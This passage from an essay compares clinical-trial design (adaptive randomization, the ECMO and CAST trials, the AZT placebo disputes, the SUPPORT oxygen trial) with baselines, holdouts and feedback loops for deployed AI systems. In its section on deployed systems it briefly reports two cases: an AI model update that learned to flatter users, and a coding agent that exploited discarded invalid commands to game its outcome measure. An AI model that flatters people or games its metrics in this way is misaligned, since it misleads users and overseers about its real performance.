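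Equipoise also tends to weaken during a trial. Once one treatment is ahead, the next patient would probably do best on it, but later patients would benefit more from a reliable answer. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review by Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), suggests that the right balance depends on how many patients are outside the trial. Nearly everyone with coronary artery disease is outside the trial, so a clear answer matters most. With a rare childhood cancer, a large share of all patients may be in the trial, so their own treatment counts for more.

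Response-adaptive randomization (RAR) is a compromise between the two aims. Patients are still assigned to treatments at random, but the odds shift toward whichever treatment has done better so far. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, long before anyone used it on patients.

### An urn that favors the winner

An early rule called play-the-winner had no randomness. After a success, the next patient got the same treatment, and after a failure, the other one. Doctors who knew the last result therefore knew the next treatment, and could hold back a very sick patient until their preferred treatment came up. In 1978, Wei and Durham published a randomized version that works like drawing balls from an urn:

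1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each patient, draw a ball, give the treatment it stands for, and put the ball back.
3. If the patient recovers, add another ball for the same treatment. If not, add one for the other treatment.

Suppose the hospital's existing practice works for 80% of patients and the new treatment for 90%. In the long run, each treatment's share of the balls is proportional to the other's failure rate, so the new treatment gets 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds. Getting there can take a long time. When both treatments usually work, most draws add another ball of the kind drawn, so the effect of luck with the first few patients fades slowly.

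### Three trials in newborns

The best-known use of the urn was in a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood while the lungs recover. Robert Bartlett reported the first newborn survivor in 1976, according to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*. He then oversaw the trial at the University of Michigan, published in 1985, for newborns with failing lungs who seemed likely to die.

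The first baby drew ECMO and survived, which brought the count to two ECMO balls and one for conventional treatment. The second drew conventional treatment and died, which brought the ECMO balls to three. The next ten all drew ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose ECMO made no difference, so the second baby would have died and the others would have lived on either treatment. The urn would still have assigned all 11 survivors to ECMO about 5% of the time. An ordinary test takes the 11-to-1 split as given, and the chance that the one death falls on the conventional side is then 1 in 12, or about 8%.

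But the death helped cause the split between treatments, because it added an ECMO ball near the start. Even if the treatments are equally good, in 62% of the runs where exactly one baby gets conventional treatment, that baby is the one who dies. Wei published the 5% figure in 1988, and Begg published the 62% figure in 1990. With only one control patient, the strength of the evidence depended almost entirely on which calculation a statistician preferred.

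Supporters of ECMO could also point to old records. At the Boston hospitals that ran the next trial, 11 of 13 comparable babies had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. That trial, known as the Harvard trial, assigned babies in equal proportions until one treatment had four deaths. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. At the death rate in the old records, eight or nine of the ten would have died, so the records greatly overstated how dangerous conventional treatment was by the time of the trial.

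If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths would have been in the conventional treatment group about 5% of the time. The doctors then gave ECMO to the next 20 babies, and one died. Those 20 cases added experience with ECMO but little to the comparison, because no babies were receiving conventional treatment at the same time.

Both American trials led to controversy over randomization and consent, as *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes. In the Harvard trial, doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not know their babies were in a trial. Some critics thought the doctors should not have withheld ECMO from anyone after the Michigan results, and others thought the comparison had stopped too soon.

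The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group ran a much larger trial in the 1990s. Throughout the trial, babies had equal odds of being referred to one of five ECMO centers or continuing conventional treatment.

| Trial | Babies in ECMO group | Deaths | Babies on conventional treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harvard, 1989, equal phase | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Harvard, 1989, ECMO-only phase | 20 | 1 | 0 | – |
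| UK, 1996 | 93 | 30 | 92 | 54 |

The UK group stopped recruiting early on the advice of its monitoring committee. The death rate was 32% with referral to ECMO and 59% without, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The Michigan trial correctly favored ECMO but made it look far too effective, although the UK figures include babies who were assigned to referral but never received ECMO.

If the 92 babies on conventional treatment had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. That was a terrible harm to accept for a reliable answer. The urn trial had not prevented it. Only one baby in that trial received conventional treatment, but the result convinced too few doctors, and the next two trials gave conventional treatment to 102 more babies.

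### Does shifting the odds help patients?

Robertson and colleagues report that researchers rarely used RAR for about 20 years after the ECMO trials. It returned in some prominent trials, including I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia, which was later extended to COVID-19. These trials use Thompson's method, now popular in machine learning as Thompson sampling. A patient's chance of getting each treatment equals the current probability that it is the best one. If the data so far make it 90% likely that the new treatment is better, the next patient has a 90% chance of getting it.

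The main objection to response-adaptive randomization (RAR) is that chance results early in a trial can lead it to assign more patients to the worse treatment. In simulated trials with a maximum of 200 patients, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) found that Thompson sampling had, in some settings, up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Hey and Kimmelman (2015) argued that the supposed ethical advantage of RAR does not withstand scrutiny in trials of two treatments or in early-phase research.

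Robertson and colleagues replied that the critics had tested only one family of methods. They simulated a wider range, running 10,000 trials for each method. In every trial, one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. In the table below, the lead is how many more patients got the better treatment than the worse one, on average. A wrong-way trial is one where more patients got the worse treatment, by a margin of more than 10% of all patients.

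| Method | Lead (200 patients) | Wrong-way trials | Successes | Lead (654 patients) | Wrong-way trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 | 0 | 0.5% | 196 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 | 461 | 4.2% | 220 |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 50 | 3.8% | 63 | 272 | 1.0% | 210 |
| Urn | 14 | 1.1% | 61 | 46 | 0.0% | 199 |
| Biased coin | 17 | 0.3% | 61 | 55 | 0.0% | 199 |
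| Everyone on the better treatment | 200 | 0% | 70 | 654 | 0% | 229 |

The damped version starts by giving each treatment an equal chance of selection and gives the data more weight as the trial continues. By the end, a treatment with a 90% probability of being better has only a 75% chance of being selected. The biased coin moves the allocation toward a chosen ratio, here the one that gives the fewest failures for a set chance of detecting a difference.

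In trials of 200 patients, Thompson sampling produced an average of five more successes than assigning treatments by coin toss. But in about one trial in 40, it gave at least 191 of the patients the worse treatment. This risk falls as the difference between the treatments grows. When the better treatment worked for more than about 40% of patients and the other for 25%, a coin toss was more likely than any of the adaptive methods to produce a trial skewed toward the worse treatment.

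Critics also object that RAR makes it harder to detect a real difference. An evenly split trial needs about 390 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the hospital's improvement from 80% to 90% at the 5% significance level. A trial that gives four-fifths of its patients the new treatment throughout needs about 720. Fewer patients get the worse treatment (about 140 instead of 200), but the answer comes about 330 patients later, and patients at other hospitals may be waiting for it.

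Robertson and colleagues note that an even split is not always the most informative, and that some adaptive methods lose no power. In the hospital example, the most informative split gives 57% of patients existing practice, which is the worse treatment. The ratio that minimizes failures while keeping the same power gives 51% of patients the new treatment. So a method can preserve power, but at these success rates it does so by staying close to an even split. In the table, too, the biased coin avoided nearly all of the wrong-way trials but gained only one success in 200 patients, while the methods that helped patients most had the risks that the critics describe.

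The case for RAR is stronger in trials with several treatments, where shifting patients away from a poor treatment is a gentler alternative to dropping it, but the evidence is still mixed. In one set of simulations with three treatments, an optimized allocation ratio raised power by two to four percentage points. In another set with five treatments, several common adaptive methods were much less likely than an even split to select the superior treatments.

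Some critics say RAR undermines its own justification, because once the assignment odds move away from 50:50, the trial favors one treatment. Robertson and colleagues answer that clinical equipoise never required evenly balanced opinion, since experts can still disagree when most of them lean one way. That seems right when the odds are 60:40, but it is harder to accept at 95:5, when the algorithm's own estimates leave almost no doubt about which treatment is better.

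### When the patients change during the trial

If the mix of patients changes during an adaptive trial, a new treatment can look better than the old one even when it isn't. Suppose the hospital's two treatments are equally effective. The first 100 patients are quite sick, and 70% recover. Half get each treatment, and by chance the new one looks slightly better, so the system gives it to 80 of the next 100 patients. These patients are healthier, and 90% recover. Over all 200 patients, about 82% recover on the new treatment and 76% on the old one, although the two treatments did about equally well within each group of 100.

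Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of this problem with 100 patients and two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% significance level. When success rates rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the method that most favored current patients wrongly found a difference between the treatments almost 25% of the time. A method that aimed for a more moderate split of patients between the treatments did so just over 5% of the time. They argue that only large trends raise the error rate this much. But these are most likely in long trials and in epidemics, and a deployed AI system may run for years.

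RAR can also underestimate a treatment that starts badly. If its first few patients happen to do poorly, fewer patients get it afterward, so later results have less chance to correct the bad start. A treatment that starts well by luck gets more patients, and their results bring its average back down. The estimated success rates therefore tend to be too low, especially for treatments that the method abandons early. A learning system's records of the actions it has given up are likely to have the same bias.

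### How trials limit the damage

The simplest safeguard is to begin with a phase in which patients have equal odds of getting each treatment, whatever the results so far. After the ECMO controversy, researchers testing the antidepressant fluoxetine used the urn again but added such a phase to avoid a lopsided trial.

A trial can also set a minimum probability of assigning each treatment. If at least 20% of the hospital's patients always get existing practice, the new treatment can never replace it completely, and the hospital can notice if existing practice improves. When the new treatment is ten points better, two fewer patients per 100 recover than if everyone had received it. The equivalent for an AI system is a holdout, a group that stays on the baseline to measure how well the baseline currently performs.

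Those patients are most useful as concurrent controls, meaning that researchers compare them only with patients treated during the same period. In the example with healthier patients, comparing each period separately would have shown no difference. This approach loses some statistical power, because researchers learn very little from periods when almost everyone got the same treatment.

Another remedy is a re-randomization test. Researchers keep every patient's outcome fixed, rerun the assignment procedure thousands of times, and count how often it produces a difference at least as large as the one in the actual trial. The 5% figure for the Michigan trial came from this kind of reasoning. The test guards against trends nobody knew about, but it can miss real effects.

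When the odds of receiving each treatment shift during a trial, there is another reason to keep interim results secret. A doctor who knows which treatment is likely to come next may let that influence which patients to enroll, so an independent statistician often handles the data. A trial can adapt only if some outcomes arrive while it is still recruiting. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, delays hardly affected statistical power as long as more than 60% of results were available by the end of recruitment.

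### What the international guideline expects

On June 25, 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials, called E20, for public comment. The US version is the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). ICH adopted other guidelines in June and November 2026 (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*; RAPS, *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*), but E20 was apparently still a draft in early December 2026.

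Under E20, a design is adaptive only if researchers specify the possible changes before the trial begins, so the guideline doesn't cover changes that someone thinks of after seeing unexpected results. Researchers have to state when they will analyze interim data, what rule they expect to follow, and how they will protect the trial's integrity. The draft recommends statistical methods that still let them depart from the rule, for example if the more effective of two doses turns out to have a safety problem.

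Under the draft ICH E20 guideline, researchers should give a "clear and compelling justification" for adapting a trial, including a comparison with designs that do not adapt. One reason is that the chance of a false positive can more than double if researchers change the number of patients in response to the estimated effect and then ignore this change in the analysis. According to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026), drug companies and European industry groups objected that adaptive designs seemed to need more justification than fixed ones.

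### Trials in which an algorithm learned

In most adaptive trials, people analyze the results a few times and use a fixed formula to adjust the odds of being assigned each treatment. HeartSteps and Oralytics, the phone programs for exercise and toothbrushing, went further by letting an algorithm learn during the study when to send messages.

The first HeartSteps trial decided at random whether to send each suggestion, using fixed odds instead of learning from people's responses. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, although this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The increase was about 66% at the start of the six weeks and then faded, so any algorithm that learned from the first week alone would have sent too many suggestions later.

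Liao and colleagues described a learning version in 2020. It updates every night and accounts for how many messages a person has had recently, since people may tire of them. It also keeps the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1, so that researchers can still compare what happens with and without one.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes Oralytics, which uses a form of Thompson sampling that takes each person's current situation into account. The algorithm could change how likely a person was to get a prompt but not their dental treatment, and that limit probably protected participants more than any statistical guarantee could.

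The researchers still had to plan for failures. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan (2024) argue that these algorithms must both protect participants and produce data that scientists can use afterward. They call this "algorithm fidelity" and propose maintaining it through planning before the trial and real-time monitoring.

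*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes the fallbacks. If the Oralytics app lost contact with the main system, it followed the latest schedule saved on the phone. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. A third fallback covered failed updates. All three were used during the trial, after problems such as missing data or an algorithm crash. MiWaves, a similar program for cannabis users, kept its last working policy when an update failed, and it also had to use its fallbacks.

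A 50% chance is an odd baseline for the "never worse" rule, since nobody had shown that random prompts were better than none. It suited a trial because the prompts were harmless and random assignment produces useful data. These fallbacks also respond only to technical failures, so none of them would have taken over if the algorithm had run smoothly while learning something false.

After the trial, the Oralytics researchers checked for false learning with a resampling analysis, which uses the trial's data to build simulated participants and runs the algorithm on them many times. If the algorithm seems to discover who benefits from prompts even when the simulated prompts have no effect, its apparent discoveries in the real trial may be noise. Ghosh and colleagues had used the same approach on HeartSteps. This analysis can show whether an algorithm learned something real, but a comparison group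 is needed to tell whether participants brushed or walked more than they would have without any learning.

### What deployed systems lack

The people in these studies had agreed to take part. Consent is difficult even in ordinary trials, where participants often believe that everything is done for their own benefit, a mistake called the therapeutic misconception. Robertson and colleagues expect odds that change during the trial to be even harder to explain. When a doctor follows a deployed AI system's recommendation, the patient may not be told that the recommendation was an experiment, much like the parents in Boston who did not know about the trial.

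A trial also ends, unlike a system that learns continuously. Trial participants accept some risk so that researchers can reach a conclusion, after which everyone can have the better treatment. If a continuously learning system always reserves 20% of patients for comparison, then 20% get the worse option for as long as it runs, unless someone decides that the question is closed. This also changes the balance that Robertson and colleagues describe, because every future patient will be in the trial too.

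The ECMO trials measured whether the baby lived, an outcome that was easy to record and hard to misread. Deployed systems often learn from clicks or ratings instead, which is how OpenAI's update to GPT-4o came to flatter its users. Missing outcomes are another problem. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which Bayesian RAR methods sent more patients to the treatment with missing results. Composer exploited a similar weakness when Cursor discarded its invalid commands.

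Trials also have independent oversight from an ethics committee, which reviews the plan beforehand, and often from a monitoring committee. A company that updates its own product usually judges the update alone. Bartlett was in a similar position in 1985, when he tested a treatment he had pioneered. He was right about ECMO, but only a trial that other people ran, with 92 babies in the control group instead of one, showed how much it helped.

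## What is the status quo when current practice is unproven or changing?

Every method so far assumes that the baseline is worth matching. The hospital in the example knows that existing practice succeeds in 80% of cases, but it may not know whether patients would do as well or better without the treatment. Doctors have sometimes left that question unanswered for years while the treatment was killing patients.

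### An accepted treatment that killed patients

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an unusual first stage, in which doctors tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and kept only the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats one of the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. So by the usual measure, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison.

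The researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks down the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
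| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Suppose a hospital in 1988 had used an AI system to treat these patients, with the drugs as its baseline and a tolerated loss of 5%. About 91.7% of patients on the drugs survived, so the rule would have required the system to keep at least 95% of that rate, or 87.1%, alive. Almost 13% of the system's patients could have died without violating the rule, compared with 3.5% on a placebo.

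Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the problem. Patients had fewer extra heartbeats, and non-fatal events such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack. The excess deaths became visible only because the trial counted deaths and included a group not taking the drugs.

Doctors may have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the warning to heart conditions that the trial never studied. If so, avoiding flecainide is now an unproven baseline for some patients with those conditions.

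### How often does accepted practice fail a test?

Trials quite often find that an established treatment is no better than a lesser one. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, counted such findings as reversals. They read every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 about a medical practice, 981 examined a new practice and 363 an established one. Among those 363, 146 (40%) were reversals, 138 supported the established practice, and 79 did neither.

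In one journal, about 40% of the tests of established medical practices went against the practice. Advisory Board (2013), a health care research company, took this to mean that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. The sample can't support that, because most practices never had such a test. Researchers rarely pay for a trial of something that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg, and journal editors like surprising results.

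The figure also changes with the sample. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 randomized trials, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. Later reviews of the evidence clearly confirmed only 209 of the 396. In cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals, which is 4% of all randomized trials and 13% of those on established practices.

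Most reversals are less dramatic than CAST. One of the 396 concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. Unwanted effects occurred in 5% of patients with the stockings and 1% of those without. An AI system could therefore have kept a promise to prevent clots as well as the stockings did without preventing any.

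### Local care or the best proven care?

Even when doctors know that a treatment works, they may disagree about who is entitled to it. One bitter dispute of this kind concerned pregnant women with HIV. The monitoring committee for the American trial of AZT (also called zidovudine) had seen a clear early benefit, and later results showed that 7.6% of babies in the AZT group were infected, compared with 22.6% in the placebo group. The treated women took the drug for about 11 weeks of pregnancy and received it by drip during labor, and their babies took it for six weeks.

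This regimen became standard in rich countries but was too expensive and complicated for many poorer ones. Researchers therefore tested shorter courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, usually against a placebo. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counted 16 such studies in the developing world and found that only one gave the drug to every group. Both US-funded studies in the United States gave all the women AZT or another effective drug.

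In a 1997 editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell argued that researchers are responsible for everyone in their trials, including the control group. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, promised every patient the "best proven" treatment. Angell thought that replacing "best" with "local" would let researchers do things to poor people abroad that they could not do at home.

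Angell also compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers followed 412 Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972. The study continued long after penicillin became widely available. Its defenders said the men probably would not have received treatment anyway.

*Ethical Issues in International Research*, by the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, sets out the other side's case:

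- The local standard of care was no treatment, so nobody was worse off for joining.
- A placebo trial needs fewer women and gives an answer sooner.
- The full course would not be available in these countries for the foreseeable future, so a comparison with it would tell their doctors little.
- If a short course worked, governments could offer it to all pregnant women with HIV.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the directors of the two US agencies behind the trials, also questioned whether the full course was the best proven care in those countries, because nobody had shown that it worked under the conditions there (*Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, 1997).

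The first argument on the commission's list is the "never worse than the status quo" rule, applied to people who had been receiving no care. The argument is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out that a researcher who brings an effective drug into a clinic changes what is possible there.

Both kinds of trial took place in Thailand. *Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) compared a short course with a placebo. *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission* (Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues, 2000) compared three shortened courses against a course similar to the American treatment. The table shows the result for the shortest course.

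| | Bangkok trial | Lallemant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Placebo | Long course |
| Babies infected, short course | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Babies infected, comparator | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| Result | Short course halved infections | Short course more than doubled infections |

The two short courses differed slightly but had similar infection rates. Whether the treatment looked like a success or a failure depended on what it was compared with.

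The defenders were right about speed, since the Bangkok trial needed only 397 women, while Lallemant and colleagues planned for 1,398 mothers and babies across their four groups. But the larger trial found that babies needed only three days of the drug if their mothers took it from the 28th week of pregnancy, with an infection rate of 4.7%, compared with 6.5% on the full course. A trial comparing the shortest course with a placebo could not have found this.

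Using the best proven care as the comparator did not protect every baby. In the group on the shortest course, about 15 more babies caught HIV than would have on the long course. The researchers stopped the shortest course at the first interim analysis and told the women who were still pregnant which treatment they were on, so that their babies could have the full six weeks.

The trial also needed a non-inferiority margin. Lallemant and colleagues set it at six percentage points because they reasoned that a larger increase in infections would outweigh the savings in money and effort. The American treatment had reduced infections by 15 points, so a new course had to reduce them by at least nine.

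The Declaration changed repeatedly during and after the dispute. According to the World Medical Association (2024), the 1996 version limited placebos to cases with no proven therapy, the 2000 version required comparison with the best current treatment, and the 2002 version added a clarification on placebos. The 2024 text still requires comparison with the best proven treatment, unless none exists, or unless there are compelling scientific reasons to use something less and patients face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result. HIV infection is serious and irreversible, so the placebo trials would probably break this rule unless their defenders could show that the full course was unproven in those countries.

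### When accepted care covers a range

Doctors give very premature babies extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes, and too little can damage their brains or kill them. When an American trial called SUPPORT began in 2005, the accepted range for oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood carries, was 85% to 95%. The trial assigned about 1,300 babies to a target in the lower part of that range (85% to 89%) or the upper part (91% to 95%).

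*Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2010) reported that 19.9% of babies in the group with the lower oxygen target died before leaving the hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher-target group. Severe eye disease was less common in the lower-target group, affecting 8.6% of survivors compared with 17.9%.

In 2013, the US Office for Human Research Protections found that the consent forms had not properly informed parents of foreseeable risks, including death. According to at least one form, the study added no predictable risk because all the treatments were standard care. Critics pointed out that doctors normally adjust oxygen for each baby across the whole range, so assigning a baby to one end of the range changed that baby's care.

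Leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, and many bioethicists defended the trial. They said that both targets were within accepted practice and that nobody had known which was safer. They also noted that babies in the trial survived more often than similar babies outside it, but that comparison is weak because the babies who joined may have been healthier to begin with. The office put its action against the researchers on hold. It later drafted guidance that would require researchers to disclose the risks of standard treatments when a trial changes which one a patient gets.

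The same problem could arise with a learning system limited to treatments doctors already use. Each recommendation would look like standard care, yet the system could move every patient to one end of the accepted range. The baseline therefore has to be the whole policy, including how often doctors choose each treatment and for whom, rather than just a list of permitted treatments.

### Four possible baselines for an AI system

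Suppose the hospital's doctors succeed with 80% of patients without AI. The original version of its AI system raised this to 84%, and the current version reaches 88%. Another hospital has a system that would reach 91% with the same patients. The company proposes a cheaper version that reaches 86%. If the rule tolerates no loss, the cheaper version is acceptable when compared with the doctors alone or the original version, but not when compared with the current version or the other hospital's system.

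| Baseline | Success rate | Does the 86% version pass? | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | Yes | Patients lose an improvement they already had |
| Original version | 84% | Yes | The same loss, on a smaller scale |
| Version in use | 88% | No | Small losses can add up over many updates |
| Best available system | 91% | No | The best system may be too expensive or hard to install |

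If the company uses the first baseline, it is in a similar position to the researchers who ran the placebo trials. In a town with no specialist, a system that is much worse than a specialist could still be better than nothing. That may be a good reason to offer the system, but it is a poor reason to keep offering it once the town could get something better.

The last baseline is closest to the Declaration of Helsinki. It is the most demanding, and it is also the hardest to use because somebody has to establish which system is best for these patients. If the company already runs a better version elsewhere, the argument from cost is weaker than it was for AZT, since copying software is cheap. The argument is somewhat stronger when the better model needs much more computing power.

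A company can use more than one of these baselines, as in the update gates that test a new version against every approved one. But none of the four would have revealed the error with the heart-rhythm drugs if both doctors and models had kept prescribing them. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the accepted treatment with no treatment.

### Why people object to the comparison

Such a comparison can meet more resistance than an untested change. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people for *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or assign patients at random to the two methods and see which works better.

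Separate groups judged each plan. People often accepted the director using badges for everyone or posters for everyone, but more people found the experiment inappropriate. The pattern appeared in several other areas, including the design of self-driving cars, and was as strong among people who knew more about science.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people expect experts to already know what works. Some also thought the director needed consent to impose a policy on half of the patients, but not to impose it on all of them.

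Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation the same year. Suppose half the public rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, while the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If people judge an experiment comparing the two by the policy they like least, everyone gives it a 2. The experiment then looks much less popular than either policy, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

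To separate the two explanations, the same person has to rate all three plans. Heck, Chabris and colleagues ran this test in 2020, in five studies with 1,955 people. Many participants still disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies, which the simpler explanation cannot account for. However, Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) titled their replication *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The objection seems real in some scenarios, but how common it is remains in dispute.

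A company that fears such objections has a reason to send an update to everyone at once. If the update is worse, it harms more people, and the company has no group on the old version to compare them with.

### How the baseline moves

The hospital could use the original model, locked, as its baseline. Feng and colleagues note that locked models get worse as hospitals change how they treat patients, which patients they see and how they take measurements. Their Type I regret compares an updated system only with the locked original, so the standard becomes easier to meet as the original gets worse.

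In the intensive care records from Boston, the original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. In the last year, an updated model could therefore have matched the locked original with a loss 25% higher than the original's at the start. The hospital could instead hold every version to the original 0.08, but if patients become harder to predict, even the best possible model might not meet that standard.

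A model can also change the outcomes by which people judge it. Imagine a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of every 100 patients who set off the alarm, 60 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond to the alarms with early antibiotics and prevent 40 of those cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so the system looks less accurate the more cases doctors prevent. If the company retrains the model on these records, the next version will learn to treat the warning signs as mostly harmless.

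Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback using records of about 130,000 critical care admissions. The specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining on data the model had already influenced.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon, doctors may withhold a demanding treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients this way and remain accurate after deployment. Such a model would pass an update gate that checks only accuracy.

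### Do doctors lose skill?

The "no AI" baseline can change too, because doctors who work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI help.

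In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three percentage points higher than the rate for unaided doctors at that time, but about three points lower than the same doctors' rate before AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but whether AI appears to improve or worsen detection can depend on when the baseline was measured.

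Critics doubted that the drop was a loss of skill. The study was observational, so something else may have changed when doctors started using AI. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

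These are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps its cause. But the cause matters less than the result for a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors if the AI fails. The doctors who would have had to take over were finding fewer growths than before, whether they had lost skill or were overworked.

### What a holdout can recover

With a holdout, a hospital can compare its system with how existing practice performs today, instead of guessing from how it performed five years ago.

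A holdout also breaks the feedback in the sepsis example. If the system records its warning for some patients without showing it to doctors, about 60 in every 100 of those patients will develop sepsis unless doctors notice the danger themselves. The company can then see that the warnings were right and retrain the model on outcomes that its warnings did not influence.

But withholding the AI system from some patients does not restore skills that doctors have lost. If the same doctors treat both groups, the patients in the holdout get doctors who have become used to AI. Measuring practice as it was before would require doctors, or whole hospitals, that have never used the system. A company could arrange this for a while by introducing its product at different sites on randomly chosen dates, but the comparison would end once the last site had it.

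The holdout also has to be fairly large. If the hospital keeps 5% of 1,000 patients on existing practice, it can measure an 80% success rate only to within about 11 points either way. With 5% of 20,000 patients, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. But if the new system's success rate is ten points higher, about 100 more of the 1,000 patients in the larger holdout would have recovered with it.

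The harm is even greater in the sepsis example, where hiding 100 warnings would lead to about 40 cases of sepsis that doctors could have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that once the hospital knows how well the warnings work. The hospital could instead hide only the borderline warnings, where doctors disagree about whether early antibiotics do more good than harm. It would then learn nothing new about the clear cases, where it has the least need to learn.

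Keeping a holdout is easiest to defend when experts still disagree about which option is better, the harm is small or reversible, and patients know that they are taking part. At Tuskegee, the extreme case of what happens without these conditions, researchers deceived the men and kept the study going after doctors had a cure. A holdout therefore needs a date or a result that will end it, and a plan for the people in it. The editorial in which Angell discussed Tuskegee also described a trial in Uganda of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV. When one of the drugs, isoniazid, proved better than a placebo, the researchers offered it to the placebo group.

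People can't always tell beforehand which group is making the sacrifice. In CAST, the 743 patients on placebo went without a widely accepted treatment and died at less than half the rate of the patients who got it.

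## Whom does a baseline guarantee protect, and from what?

Once the hospital has chosen a baseline, it has to decide whose results to compare with it. Suppose a new version of its system raises the overall recovery rate from 80% to 84%, so it would pass any test based on that rate. But for one patient in ten, say those with kidney disease, the rate falls from 80% to 65%, while for the others it rises from 80% to about 86%. Among 1,000 patients, the update produces about 55 more recoveries in the larger group and 15 fewer in the smaller one.

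If the hospital notices this, it can keep patients with kidney disease on the old version and give everyone else the new one. The overall rate then rises to 85.5%, so protecting the smaller group also improves the average. Finding out which group needs protection is the hard part.

### Guarantees for groups

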